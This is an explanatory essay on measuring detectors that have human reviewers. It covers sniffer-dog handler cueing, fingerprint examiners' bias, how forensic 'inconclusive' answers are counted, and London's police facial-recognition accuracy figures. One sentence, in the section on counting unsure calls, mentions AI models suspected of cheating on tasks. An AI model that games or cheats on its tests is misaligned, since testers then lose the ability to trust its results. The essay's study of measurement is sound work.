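Lit and colleagues recruited 18 handlers and their dogs from law enforcement agencies. All the teams were certified to detect drugs, explosives or both. Each team searched four rooms of a church twice, making 144 searches in all. Each search lasted five minutes, according to UC Davis (2011), where the researchers worked. The experimenters told the handlers that every room might contain up to three of their target scents, and that in two of the rooms a piece of red paper would mark the scent's location. In fact they had hidden no drugs or explosives anywhere, so every call was a false alarm.

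One room had neither paper nor decoys, one had only the red paper, one had only decoys (hidden sausages and tennis balls), and one had the paper at the site of a decoy. This let the experimenters compare places the handler had reason to suspect with places likely to attract the dog. When a handler called an alert, an observer who did not know the room's setup recorded the location.

The handlers made 225 calls, an average of 12.5 per team. As Ensminger and Papet report, handlers made at least one call in 85% of the searches, or about 122 of 144, and apparently only one team made no calls. The average number of calls did not differ between the four conditions, but their locations did. In the rooms with red paper, handlers called more alerts at the paper than anywhere else. They also called more alerts at the paper than at the unmarked decoys. Correct searches, meaning those without any calls,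 were more common in the rooms without paper.

These results are compatible, because the paper could change how the calls were spread without changing their number. Two searches with one call each have the same average as one search with two calls and one with none. Whether the paper made the teams less accurate therefore depends on what counts as a case. It increased the share of empty rooms where the handler called an alert, but not the average number of false calls. A free search, like Cazares's search of a road for bombs, has no fixed number of non-targets, as *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* explains, so counting by location isn't possible.

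A dog team is a useful model of a machine with a reviewer because a person makes the final call on the detector's signal, and only that call is recorded. The experiment also avoids the uncertainty about ground truth that makes field records hard to interpret. Ensminger and Papet point out that a handler can cue a dog to a place if he merely believes drugs are there. The experiment therefore undermines an argument that an Iowa court accepted, that a handler could have cued a dog to the place where officers found drugs only if he had known they were there.

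### How much the experiment proves

The number of false calls alone can't show that handlers' beliefs affect performance, though Lit and colleagues took the overwhelming number as confirmation. All the handlers had heard that any of the rooms might contain scent, and no group searched believing the rooms were empty, so the teams might have made many of the 225 calls without that belief. The cluster of calls at the red paper is much better evidence, because the paper meant something to the handlers and presumably very little to the dogs.

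Nobody filmed the searches, and the observers did not judge whether a dog had given its trained response, so no one can tell how many calls came from cued dogs and how many from handlers who misread ordinary sniffing. Lit, a former dog handler, told UC Davis that researchers should repeat the study with video. Whether the dog was cued or the handler misread it doesn't change the measured accuracy, because the call is wrong either way, but it matters a good deal for the remedy. A second person watching a video could catch a misreading but would probably agree with the handler if the dog had been cued.

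Ensminger and Papet also suspected leftover odour. At the start of each day, an experimenter carried bagged marijuana and gunpowder into all four rooms and briefly set the containers down by the door, to keep up the pretence. The study had no comparison room that the drugs and explosives had never entered. Lit and colleagues answered that no dog had alerted near where the containers had stood. Leftover odour may explain some of the scattered alerts, but it could explain the cluster only if it had collected at the red paper.

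The objection that the handlers had good reason to trust the paper is harder to dismiss. Suppose a handler working with the dog from the example above is 95% sure that the paper marks a scent, which is odds of 19 to 1. If the dog doesn't alert there, the odds fall by a factor of nine, to about 2 to 1, and the handler would still be right to think that the scent was probably there. Ensminger and Papet compare the experiment to a case in which police have watched a suspect drive off with a pound of marijuana and leave the car without it. An officer who only finds a driver's behaviour suspicious has a much weaker expectation, so expectation may well have a smaller effect in ordinary traffic stops.

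This objection is a fair defence of the handlers' reasoning, but it doesn't make their calls better measurements. Handlers are supposed to report what the dog did, and their calls also depended on a sheet of paper.

### Later tests with dogs

Lit described the study to NPR as "a real career-ender". Trainers and handlers denounced it, many felt she had tricked them, and she couldn't get their cooperation for further research. A dog-sport blog post, *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014), describes a 2012 study that concluded the opposite, that dogs indicated target scents independently of their handlers' beliefs. Even in that study, false alerts seemed to rise with the handlers' beliefs, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence against an effect.

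DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, tested 20 professional and 39 sport scent-detection teams. Each team searched three areas. The first two each contained a target, and the third was empty. The experimenters told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and one empty area, and told the rest nothing about the number. In the empty area, 40% of the professional handlers and 51% of the sport handlers made a false call. Knowing the number of targets made no significant difference to either rate.

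This result is only a weak challenge to Lit and colleagues. In a survey afterwards, the informed handlers reported that they had expected to find something in the third area as much as the others had. Many teams had missed a target in the first two areas, so even an informed handler might reasonably have thought that one remained. The professional groups were also tiny. Only eight professional handlers made a false call in the empty area, and the difference between the groups would have been significant only if they had split about seven to one.

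Knowledge did change how the sport teams searched. Uninformed handlers spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. Two of the eight informed sport handlers who had found both targets still made a false call, although they had every reason to know that nothing was left. This suggests that some false calls have little to do with expecting a target.

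The same researchers compared single-blind with double-blind searches, using 14 of the professional teams and all 39 sport teams. In a single-blind search, the handler doesn't know where the target is, but an observer does. In a double-blind search, nobody present is supposed to know. DeChant, who knew the location, watched one search and faced a wall during the other, and accuracy was about the same in both. The handlers didn't know the location in either search, so the comparison tests whether an informed observer gives away the answer, not whether a handler's own belief matters. DeChant and colleagues caution that the observer knew about unintentional cueing, and that a less impartial observer might still influence a team.

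Videos recorded by DeChant and colleagues show why a dog's behaviour can be hard to read. When a team missed a target, the dog had usually sniffed at it for longer than at a comparable empty spot, by about 3 seconds for sport dogs and 9.5 seconds for professional ones. A handler who treated longer sniffing as a possible sign of a target could find more targets, but DeChant and colleagues warn that a handler who strongly expected a target might make a false call based on the same behaviour.

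### Fingerprints and a false story

A fingerprint stays the same whatever its examiner expects, so any effect of expectation must come from the reading. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested this in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006). They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match in a real case about five years earlier. The examiners did not recognise the prints. The researchers told them, falsely, that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, a well-known error in their profession. One examiner called a match again, three decided that the prints came from different people, and one found too little information to decide.

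With five examiners, the experiment can't show how common such reversals are. No comparison group re-examined old prints without the story, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency. The researchers compared the new calls with earlier casework rather than with known sources for the prints, so a changed call was not necessarily wrong. Still, three complete reversals out of five are hard to explain by inconsistency alone. The result also shows that expectation can reduce detections. Lit and colleagues could find only false alarms, because their rooms contained nothing to detect.

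As with the red paper, the examiners had some reason to believe what they heard. But a court treats a fingerprint match as separate from the rest of the evidence. If an examiner knows that the suspect has confessed and lets this decide whether a doubtful print matches, the court will count the confession twice.

### What blinding removes and what it costs

Blinding keeps information from reviewers so that it can't influence their judgments. A handler who doesn't know which suitcase is under suspicion can't favour it, provided nobody else in the room gives it away. But the handler can still expect to find a target somewhere.

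Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, designed double-blind certification tests in which he rolls dice to decide where the drugs go. Sometimes the dice produce several empty searches in a row, and he told NPR that some new teams had failed such a sequence because the handlers kept working a clean car until they saw something that wasn't there. Blinding didn't remove the handlers' general belief that a test must contain drugs. Ensminger and Papet recommend including empty searches in all training and testing, which would at least show how often a team calls an alert when there is nothing to find.

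Karpinsky and colleagues tested 56 explosives teams without telling the handlers where the targets were or how many there were, and none would have passed the certification standard. The dogs' most frequent false alerts were to marker pens and anti-static bags, probably more because of the smell than because of what handlers believed. The trials had no comparison group of informed handlers, so they can't show how many false calls blinding prevented. The blinded teams also didn't share a common threshold for calling an alert. In realistic scenarios, teams at the first site responded to 45% of the explosives and 7% of the empty or distracting items, compared with 65% and 15% at the second site. Sensitivity (d′) was similar at the two sites, at 1.35 and 1.42, so the second group mostly seems to have called alerts more readily.

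Partial safeguards against cueing are easy to mistake for blinding. In a Michigan case, a handler led her dog around a test car as well as the suspect's car, and the dog alerted only at the suspect's. The court thought this made cueing less likely, but the handler knew which car was the suspect's, so a dog following her cues would also have alerted only there.

Proper blinding is difficult at a traffic stop because the officer who becomes suspicious may also handle the dog. A police force would need a second handler who knows nothing about the case, and the driver would have to wait. Searches may also take longer, as in DeChant's empty area, where they took an extra 69 seconds. The greatest drawback is losing useful information, but a force can avoid most of this loss by having the handler record a call before somebody else combines it with the tip.

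That separation also suits a system with a human reviewer. A gunshot reviewer who doesn't know it is the Fourth of July will probably confirm more fireworks as gunshots, so somebody should take the date into account when deciding whether to send a patrol. But a tester who wants to measure how well the reviewer can tell gunshots from fireworks by ear should withhold the date from the reviewer.

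## How to count an unsure answer

So far, we have counted the 170 unsure calls in the invented example as dismissals, but there are other ways to count them. Forensic scientists have argued at length over which to use. Their reviewers, called examiners, compare two bullets, fingerprints or handwriting samples and decide whether they have the same source. An examiner can report an identification (same source), an exclusion or elimination (different sources), or "inconclusive", which is the unsure call.

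How to count unsure answers matters in court because the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision lists a method's error rate as one of the things a judge should consider before admitting expert evidence. Jurors might not examine the error rate any further. Epstein (2020), a journalist who sat on a Brooklyn jury in 2009, recalls that an expert matched shell casings to a gun from the defendants' car, and that no juror questioned this testimony during deliberations.

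### Unsure reviewers and unclear evidence

A reviewer's unsure call is different from ambiguity in the evidence. In *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, Biedermann (2026) insists on this distinction because examiners and researchers often call a bullet "inconclusive" when they mean that someone gave an inconclusive answer about it.

Unsure answers and poor evidence usually go together, but not always. In a 2021 test by Law and Morris, one pair of cartridge cases came from a gun whose smooth surfaces left few repeatable marks. Fifteen of the 17 examiners answered "inconclusive" and two did not, although the evidence was equally poor for all of them. An examiner can also be unsure when the evidence is clear. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a pair that every examiner but one judges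 correctly, while the remaining examiner is unsure.

Answering "unsure" can still be sensible. Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) defend the answer with decision theory in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* To illustrate such a defence, suppose that a wrong confirmation carries a penalty of 20 units, a wrong dismissal carries a penalty of 4, and an unsure answer always carries a penalty of 1, perhaps for a second test. If the chance that the case is a target is p, confirming has an expected penalty of 20 × (1 − p), and dismissing has an expected penalty of 4 × p. Confirming has the lowest expected penalty when p is above 95%, dismissing does when p is below 25%, and answering "unsure" does in between.

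A reviewer who can answer "unsure" therefore has two thresholds. Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, describes forensic examiners as giving definite answers above the upper threshold and below the lower one, and no definite answer in between. The thresholds depend on the penalties the reviewer assigns. A reviewer who assigned a penalty of only 2 units to a wrong confirmation would confirm whenever p was above 50%. Two reviewers who assigned different penalties could agree that the chance of a target was 60% and still give different answers.

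### Five counting rules

In the example, the reviewer confirms 60 of the 100 targets and is unsure about 20. Of the 9,900 non-targets, the reviewer confirms 45 and is unsure about 150. The table shows the results for the machine and reviewer together under five rules.

| Unsure calls count as | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 80% | 1.97% | 2.90 |
| No detection | 60% | 0.45% | 2.86 |
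| Nothing (dropped) | 75% | 0.46% | 3.28 |
| Errors | 60% | 1.97% | 2.31 |
| Correct answers | 80% | 0.45% | 3.45 |

Dropping the unsure calls removes them from the totals as well, so the hit rate becomes 60 out of 80 and the false alarm rate 45 out of 9,750.

Only the first two rules describe something a user could do. A police force can send a patrol after every unsure call or after none of them, and the almost equal d′ values show that choosing between these policies amounts to moving a threshold. The "errors" rule treats an unsure call as a dismissal if the case was a target and as a detection if it wasn't. The "correct answers" rule does the reverse. Following either rule would require already knowing the truth, so 2.31 and 3.45 don't measure anyone's ability to tell targets from non-targets. Dropping unsure calls raises d′ because it removes the cases the reviewer found hard. Albright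 considers low error rates of this kind circular, because examiners naturally do well on the cases they find easier to judge.

The choice between the first two rules should depend on what happens after an unsure call. ShotSpotter publishes some unclear sounds as "probable gunfire" and the police respond, so those calls count as detections. If an unsure call leads to no action, it should not count as a detection. Testers of AI models face a similar choice when they suspect that a model cheated on a task but can't confirm it.

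Most published forensic error rates include inconclusive answers in the total but not among the errors, according to CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics. In one handwriting study, 86 examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers and wrongly attributed them to the same writer 114 times, so the researchers reported a false positive rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that this method effectively counts inconclusive answers as correct. Excluding them leaves 3,166 decisions and raises the rate to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that inconclusive answers don't count as correct either, because they don't add to the true positive or true negative rates.

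The table helps to explain this disagreement. Counting unsure calls as correct instead of as no detection changes the hit rate but leaves the false alarm rate at 0.45%. A reader who is told only that the system wrongly rejected 20% of targets may assume that it detected the other 80%, but that counts the unsure calls as correct. Publishing the 60% hit rate as well prevents that mistake.

### Bullets under the same rules

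Dropping the inconclusive answers made little difference to the handwriting figure because they were only 15% of the total. They were just over half of the total in a large firearms study by Monson and colleagues (2023), in which 173 American examiners compared pairs of bullets. These are their answers, leaving out the few bullets they considered unsuitable:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
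|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |

If a target is a pair from the same gun, the five rules give the following results.

| Inconclusive answers count as | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 97.1% | 66.2% | 1.48 |
| No detection | 76.6% | 0.7% | 3.18 |
| Nothing (dropped) | 96.3% | 2.0% | 3.84 |
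| Errors | 76.6% | 66.2% | 0.31 |
| Correct answers | 97.1% | 0.7% | 4.35 |

People could use these answers to argue either that examiners are barely better than chance or that they are almost perfect. Even the d′ of 3.84 from dropping inconclusive answers looks too high. Arkes and Mellers noted in 2002 that d′ for medical tests doesn't usually exceed 3, and that experts examining slides for cervical cancer reached only 1.6.

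The first two rules give very different values of d′ here, unlike in the invented example. They would agree if examiners placed every pair on one scale of similarity and the two bell curves had equal widths. Laboratory policy may be one reason they disagree. The FBI does not let its examiners eliminate a gun on the basis of fine, individual marks unless they have access to a firearm of the same make and model. FBI staff did not take part in this study, but Luby and Kadane suspect that other laboratories have the same policy, and they separately analysed the examiners who never eliminated a gun on the basis of individual marks.

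For that group, the false alarm rate is 0.4% if inconclusive answers count as correct and 100% if they are dropped, because the only definite answer these examiners gave about bullets from different guns was a mistaken identification.

### Whether an unsure answer can be wrong

Itiel Dror, who led the fingerprint experiment with the false story about Madrid, and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer can be an error. Biedermann and Kotsoglou criticized their argument premise by premise in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle* (2021).

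Dror and Scurich point out that if an inconclusive answer never counts as an error, an examiner can get a perfect score by giving it every time. Biedermann and Kotsoglou concede that examiners could misuse the answer this way, and that even moderate overuse makes the error rate look better than it is. But they don't think the possibility of misuse makes the answer an error. An examiner who was always inconclusive would also be useless, and a study can show this by reporting how often examiners gave inconclusive answers.

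The next premise is that a pair of prints or bullets either does or does not contain enough information for a definite conclusion, so "inconclusive" is wrong when it does and a definite answer is wrong when it doesn't. Biedermann and Kotsoglou reply that evidence can make a conclusion more or less probable but can't determine what an examiner should report, because that also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The reviewers who both put the chance of a target at 60% are an example, since nothing in the evidence determines whose thresholds are right.

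Dror and Scurich also argue that when some examiners identify a pair as a match and others call it inconclusive, at least some of them must be mistaken. This follows only if each pair has exactly one correct answer. Biedermann and Kotsoglou think the disagreement shows only that some examiners are more assertive than others. Some examiners could also be careless, but we can't tell from the disagreement alone which explanation is right.

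To put their view into practice, Dror and Scurich proposed that a panel of experts or a majority of the study's participants should sort the test pairs into same source, different source and inconclusive. Examiners would lose marks for answers that differed from these labels. In a commentary on the proposal, Weller and Morris (2020) pointed out that an examiner who correctly identified a pair that the majority found inconclusive would be marked wrong, a problem Biedermann and Kotsoglou also stress. Dror and Scurich accepted this because they cared whether the examiner had a justified basis for the conclusion, not whether it happened to be true.

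An examiner who guessed whether cartridge cases too smooth to compare came from the same gun would have an even chance of being right, but no laboratory should want such an answer in court. Guessing already lowers an examiner's score on a long enough test with known sources, because it produces many false identifications. Accuracy can therefore be measured without counting "inconclusive" as a third correct answer alongside "same gun" and "different guns". The researchers know which gun fired each cartridge case, and a panel's label would replace that fact with an opinion. A supervisor reviewing a single piece of casework doesn't know the true source, so he or she can check only whether the examiner's answer was justified.

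Arkes and Koehler (2022) reject both labels. They argue that "inconclusive" is never the true state of the world, so an examiner who gives that answer has asserted nothing that could be right or wrong. They would leave such answers out of the error rate. This rule is attractive because the rate then describes the examiners' definite answers, which are the most likely to convict or clear someone. It is a reasonable way to count false assertions, but a reader who sees only the 2.0% figure for bullets cannot tell that examiners reached no conclusion on two-thirds of the pairs from different guns.

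Those missing conclusions can leave an innocent gun owner under suspicion when an examiner won't say that the owner's bullets don't match those from the crime scene. CSAFE's researchers found that examiners seem more willing to declare a match on some evidence of similarity than to rule one out on a comparable amount of dissimilarity. This is the best reason to take Dror and Scurich's complaint seriously, even if "error" is the wrong word for a missing conclusion.

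### Correct answers and appropriate ones

In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology divide the dispute into two questions. Method performance is how well a method's answers distinguish same-source from different-source pairs, which can be measured only against ground truth. Method conformance is whether the examiner followed the method's procedures. An inconclusive answer is neither correct nor incorrect, but it is inappropriate if the written criteria for an identification or exclusion were met. An identification made without meeting the criteria is also inappropriate, even if it turns out to be true.

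This keeps the sensible part of Dror and Scurich's position without counting true answers as errors. But it requires written criteria. Most American firearms examiners make an identification when they find "sufficient agreement" between the marks, with no set number of marks required. It is hard to show that an examiner has broken such a loose rule. Swofford and colleagues recognise that frequent disagreement among examiners may mean that a method is poorly defined, and for firearms that may be the more urgent problem.

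They would measure performance by publishing the full table of answers instead of choosing a counting rule. They illustrate why with two imaginary methods. Both give a wrong definite answer for 1% of same-source pairs and 1% of different-source pairs, so their error rates are identical. The first method is inconclusive for 10% of same-source pairs and 40% of different-source pairs, and the second reverses these figures. An inconclusive answer is therefore four times as likely for different-source pairs under the first method, but four times as likely for same-source pairs under the second.

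Guyll and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, consider several ways of treating inconclusive answers and favour reporting a likelihood ratio for each answer, which is its rate among same-source pairs divided by its rate among different-source pairs. For the bullets, the ratio for "inconclusive" is 20.5% ÷ 65.5%, or about 0.31. In a fingerprint study by Ulery and colleagues (2011), Luby and Kadane found that examiners were 2.2 times as likely to reach no conclusion when the prints matched as when they did not. An inconclusive answer was therefore evidence against a match for the bullets but evidence for a match in the fingerprint study.

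Applying these ratios to a real case would be unwise, because they partly reflect the test materials. The fingerprint researchers deliberately included poor prints, and the bullet researchers used only one brand of ammunition. But the ratios show that an unsure call is not always neutral. In the invented example it is nearly neutral, with a ratio of 0.73, because the reviewer is unsure about 22% of the alerted targets and 30% of the alerted non-targets.

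### Three-by-two tables in medicine

Medical tests also produce unclear results, and researchers can report them in a three-by-two table with the same information as NIST's, showing three possible results for two true states, diseased and healthy. Biedermann and Kotsoglou describe two summaries that medical researchers use with this table. The test yield is the share of results that were definite, and the "effectiveness" is the share of all results that were both definite and correct. For the bullets, the yield is 49% and the effectiveness is 48%. An examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would have a yield of zero, so the yield would reveal the loophole without counting those answers as errors. Effectiveness also depends on the mix of cases. Examiners gave the right answer for 77% of the same-gun pairs but only 34% of the others, so a test with a larger share of same-gun pairs would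 have produced a higher figure.

Schuetz and colleagues (2012), studying scans of the heart's arteries, argued for a stricter approach called "intention to diagnose". It counts an unreadable scan as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy, which is the "errors" rule from the tables above. The name follows "intention to treat", the principle in drug trials that the results include everyone assigned to a treatment, even those who stop taking it. The rule suits a buyer who wants to know how many patients will leave the clinic with a correct diagnosis, since an unreadable scan doesn't provide one.

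The rule is too harsh if readers take its false alarm rate literally. It gives 66% for the bullets, although examiners wrongly matched only 20 of the 2,842 pairs from different guns. A court would not consider a refusal to answer as bad as a false match. The rule works better as one end of a range. Luby and Kadane note that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration effectively does this, by counting unclear results first as correct and then as incorrect. In the invented example, the range is 60% to 80% for the hit rate and 0.45% to 1.97% for the false alarm rate. For the bullets, the false alarm rate ranges from 0.7% to 66%, which shows that the counting rule matters more than anything else.

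### Dividing unsure answers between examiners and cases

Luby and Kadane propose to look at who was unsure about what. Suppose eight examiners judge four pairs, and a quarter of all the answers are inconclusive. If two examiners were unsure about everything and the other six about nothing, the examiners are responsible. If everyone was unsure about the same pair and about no other, the pair is responsible. Real results fall between these extremes, so Luby and Kadane calculate how much the share of inconclusive answers varies from examiner to examiner and from pair to pair:

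examiners' share of responsibility = variance between examiners ÷ (variance between examiners + variance between pairs)

For fingerprints, this attributes 6.5% of the inconclusive answers on matching prints to the examiners, and 15.5% of those on non-matching prints. For bullets, the figure is 53% when they came from the same gun, and 74% when they came from different guns and the examiners sometimes made eliminations from individual marks. Luby and Kadane then count these shares of the inconclusive answers as failures. For the last group, this would turn a false alarm rate of 0.8% into a failure rate of roughly 43%. They also fit a more elaborate statistical model, because examiners saw different pairs and some saw only three same-gun pairs.

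The method shows a real difference between the two studies, although the fingerprints may have varied more in quality than the bullets did. But it can detect excessive caution only when some examiners are more cautious than others. The examiners who never eliminated a gun based on individual marks almost always answered "inconclusive" for bullets from different guns. The formula attributes only 25% of those answers to the examiners and the rest to the bullets, even though the most likely cause is a policy the examiners shared.

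Biedermann welcomes the attention to patterns but asks how a proportion of inconclusive answers can be errors if no single one can be. Luby and Kadane write "failure rate" instead of "error rate", but he doubts that judges will know how to use the distinction. He sees more use in publishing each examiner's own record, because a pooled figure makes poor examiners look better than they are and good ones look worse. Ultimately he would replace the three answers with a report of how strongly the marks support one source over two, which would leave no unsure answers to count.

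### Signal detection with three answers

Albright proposes a smaller change to the tests. Examiners would always have to choose between identification and elimination, and then rate their confidence on an eight-point scale. Researchers could draw an ordinary ROC curve from the ratings, but Albright expects examiners to resist a test that forbids "inconclusive".

A 2023 analysis of the bullet study kept all three answers (elimination, inconclusive and identification) by extending signal detection theory. It assumed three bell curves, for matching, non-matching and inconclusive evidence, and two thresholds separating the answers. With three curves, the area under the ROC curve becomes a volume under a surface, which is the probability that one case drawn from each category will fall in the right order, with the matching pair scoring highest and the non-matching pair lowest. The examiners scored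 0.52, compared with 0.17 (one in six) for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

The analysts made clear that this number rests on invented data. No firearms study had included pairs that were inconclusive by design, so they assumed that the share of inconclusive evidence equalled the share of inconclusive answers, for matching and non-matching bullets separately. The model also treats inconclusive evidence as a third true state, which Biedermann and Kotsoglou reject in Dror and Scurich's proposal. The model may become useful if somebody runs a study with independently graded evidence.

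An ordinary ROC curve can accommodate three ordered answers, although the analysts consider the three-way method necessary. Counting the inconclusive answers first as no detection and then as detections gives two points on one curve. For the bullets, the first point has a hit rate of 76.6% and a false alarm rate of 0.7%, and the second has a hit rate of 97.1% and a false alarm rate of 66.2%. If straight lines join these points to each other and to the corners, the area under them is 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means there is a 90% chance that a random same-gun pair received a more match-like answer than a random different-gun pair, with ties counting as half. The calculation requires neither bell curves nor a third kind of truth. The area can't replace the full table, because NIST's two imaginary methods have the same area even though they use "inconclusive" differently.

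### Answers in tests and in casework

All these calculations rely on examiners answering as they would at work. Dror and Scurich worry that examiners choose "inconclusive" more often when they know that someone is scoring them, since the usual rule doesn't count that answer as an error but does count a false identification as one.

The available numbers fit this suspicion. Examiners gave inconclusive answers to 45% of the 8,641 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases in Monson and colleagues' full study, and to 51% in a 2022 study by Best and Gardner. In a survey, firearms examiners estimated that only 20% of their casework conclusions were inconclusive. Another study put the casework figure at 40%, but its researchers doubted that number.

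The comparison is weak evidence, because tests and casework contain different material. Two-thirds of the bullet pairs in the test came from different guns, and examiners were unsure about these more often than about same-gun pairs. If examiners behaved in casework exactly as in the test, and 57% of their pairs came from the same gun, they would be inconclusive 40% of the time. The survey's 20% is harder to explain this way, since almost every pair would have to come from the same gun. But real evidence may also be clearer than test material, and examiners may misremember how often they were unsure. Hofmann, Carriquiry and VanderPlas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, also found stark differences in inconclusive rates between regions with different norms for training and reporting.

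If the suspicion is right, even a small change in behaviour would matter. If the examiners had turned just 2% of their 1,861 inconclusive answers about different guns into mistaken identifications in casework, false identifications would have risen from 20 to 57, and the false alarm rate from 0.7% to 2.0%. A laboratory could check whether examiners behave differently in casework by mixing in test pairs, so that they don't know which answers will be scored. Biedermann notes that forensic scientists have been calling for such blind tests for decades.

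## Who decides whether an alert was true: police facial recognition

A laboratory that mixes test pairs into its casework knows the right answers for those pairs, but police who scan a crowd for wanted people usually don't know whether an alert is correct. They can find out by stopping the person and checking who it is. Otherwise, they have only an officer's opinion of whether two photographs match, and that opinion can enter the statistics as the truth.

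### From the watchlist to the identity check

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. Garbett (2026) explains in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to every face on the list. If a score exceeds the threshold, the system raises an alert. Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the police to stop using the technology, but this part of her account is undisputed.

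An officer on the street, with help from the system's operator if needed, then reviews the alert and decides whether to approach the person. College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), which sets out the official vocabulary for forces in England and Wales, calls this step adjudication. The officer should allow for things that can cause the system to make errors, such as dim light or a head covering. In the next step, engagement, officers speak to the person to find out who it is. They have to be quick because the person is still walking, and some people disappear before anyone can check them.

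A target here is anyone on the watchlist, whether or not the police intend to arrest them. London's watchlists include people wanted by the courts or the police, and people under court orders, such as sex offenders, whom officers may only want to check. The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes an operation in 2026 in which officers briefly questioned a man after an alert and let him go. The police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, so the system may well have identified him correctly.

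### Forty-two alerts in the London trials

Between 2016 and 2019, the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, tested live facial recognition ten times. Fussey and Murray observed the last six trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), partly from the control rooms where officers discussed the matches. The system produced 46 matches, of which 42 were eligible for analysis.

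| What happened | Alerts | Was the match right? |
|---|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 | Nobody checked |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 | Nobody could check |
| Officers stopped the person and checked their identity | 14 | No |
| Officers stopped the person and checked their identity | 8 | Yes |

Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts, or 38.1%. They let those people pass without checking them, so the rejection rate doesn't show how often the machine was wrong.

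Of the 22 people whose identity officers checked, 14 (63.6%) were the wrong person. This figure reflects the performance of the machine and the reviewers together, since both had to accept a match before officers stopped anyone. It is the likelihood, in these trials, that a person officers stopped had been misidentified.

The best-known figure, 81%, comes from adding the 16 rejected matches, the 4 lost people and the 14 wrong matches, which makes 34 of 42. It measures how often an alert failed to lead to a verified match. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the technology was "81% inaccurate", but that assumes all 20 unchecked matches were wrong. Based on the identity checks alone, the machine's precision could be anywhere from 19%, if all 20 were wrong, to 67%, if all 20 were right.

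The machine's precision was probably near the lower end of the range. Fussey and Murray noticed a presumption to intervene among the officers, and people inclined to intervene will mostly reject only poor matches. If the officers were right to reject all 16, only the four lost people remain in doubt, and the precision was between 19% and 29%. On the same assumption, the officers were a useful filter, rejecting 16 of the 30 false matches whose outcome is known, but they went after the other 14.

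Fussey and Murray describe matches as "non-credible", as verified to be incorrect or as "verifiably correct", which separates the officers' opinions from the results of identity checks. They avoid calling the 34 alerts "false positives", a term that would imply somebody knew the 16 rejected matches were false. The term could also be confused with the false positive rate, which divides false alerts by the number of people scanned.

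### One crowd and three percentages

The police gave much more flattering figures for the trials. DIGIT reported that Johanna Morley, the force's senior technologist, said the system raised a false alert for only one in 1,000 faces scanned. The police also said the cameras identified 70% of suspects.

Both claims can be true alongside the 81%. If the 42 alerts came from a crowd of 34,000 people, of whom 11 or 12 were on the watchlist, the eight correct alerts would give a hit rate of about 70%. If the other 34 alerts were all false, there would be one false alert for every 1,000 people in the crowd, and 81% of the alerts would still be false.

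The figure per face is so small because almost no one who walks past a camera is on the watchlist or triggers an alert. It is practically the false alarm rate, and someone deciding whether to walk past the cameras might reasonably want to know it. An officer looking at an alert, like Cazares's airport operator, needs to know what share of alerts are false.

Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, accuses the police of choosing the denominator that makes the system look accurate. One of its examples is a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, where the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and the system raised eight alerts, seven of them false. The false alert rate was 0.081% of faces scanned, although 87.5% of the alerts were wrong.

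The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that they got one false alert and no correct ones. The false alert rate was therefore about 0.0003% of faces scanned. A single alert is almost no evidence of how reliable the next one would be, but the result shows that a system can have a very low false alert rate per face without finding anyone on the watchlist.

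The group's own headline figure has a different problem. It found that about 85% of the Metropolitan Police's matches from 2016 to May 2023 were false, but 95 of the 150 false matches came from one event, the Notting Hill Carnival of 2017. In its table of deployments from January 2022 onwards, only 3 of 19 matches are false. The pooled figure was accurate as history but a poor guide to the system that London was using in 2023. (The group's text gives 175 matches in total, while its table adds up to 177, and only the second number produces the 84.7% that it quotes.)

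Comparisons between years can mislead in the same way. The South West Londoner, a local news site, reported that the rate of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The improvement is real, but the 2020 figure seems to come from eight alerts on one day. It is the same as the rate at Oxford Circus, and Big Brother Watch's table has no other alerts for 2020.

### The official definitions of true and false

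The College of Policing has four labels for an alert, depending on whether officers spoke to the person.

| Label | How officers arrive at it |
|---|---|
| True alert | They decide that the two images show the same person |
| Confirmed true alert | They speak to the person and decide that it is the one on the watchlist |
| False alert | The operator decides from the images that they show different people, and nobody approaches the person |
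| Confirmed false alert | They speak to the person and decide that it is someone else |

Without the word "confirmed", the labels "true" and "false" record only the reviewer's judgment. There is no label for an alert that nobody could resolve, so whoever keeps the record has to label it true or false.

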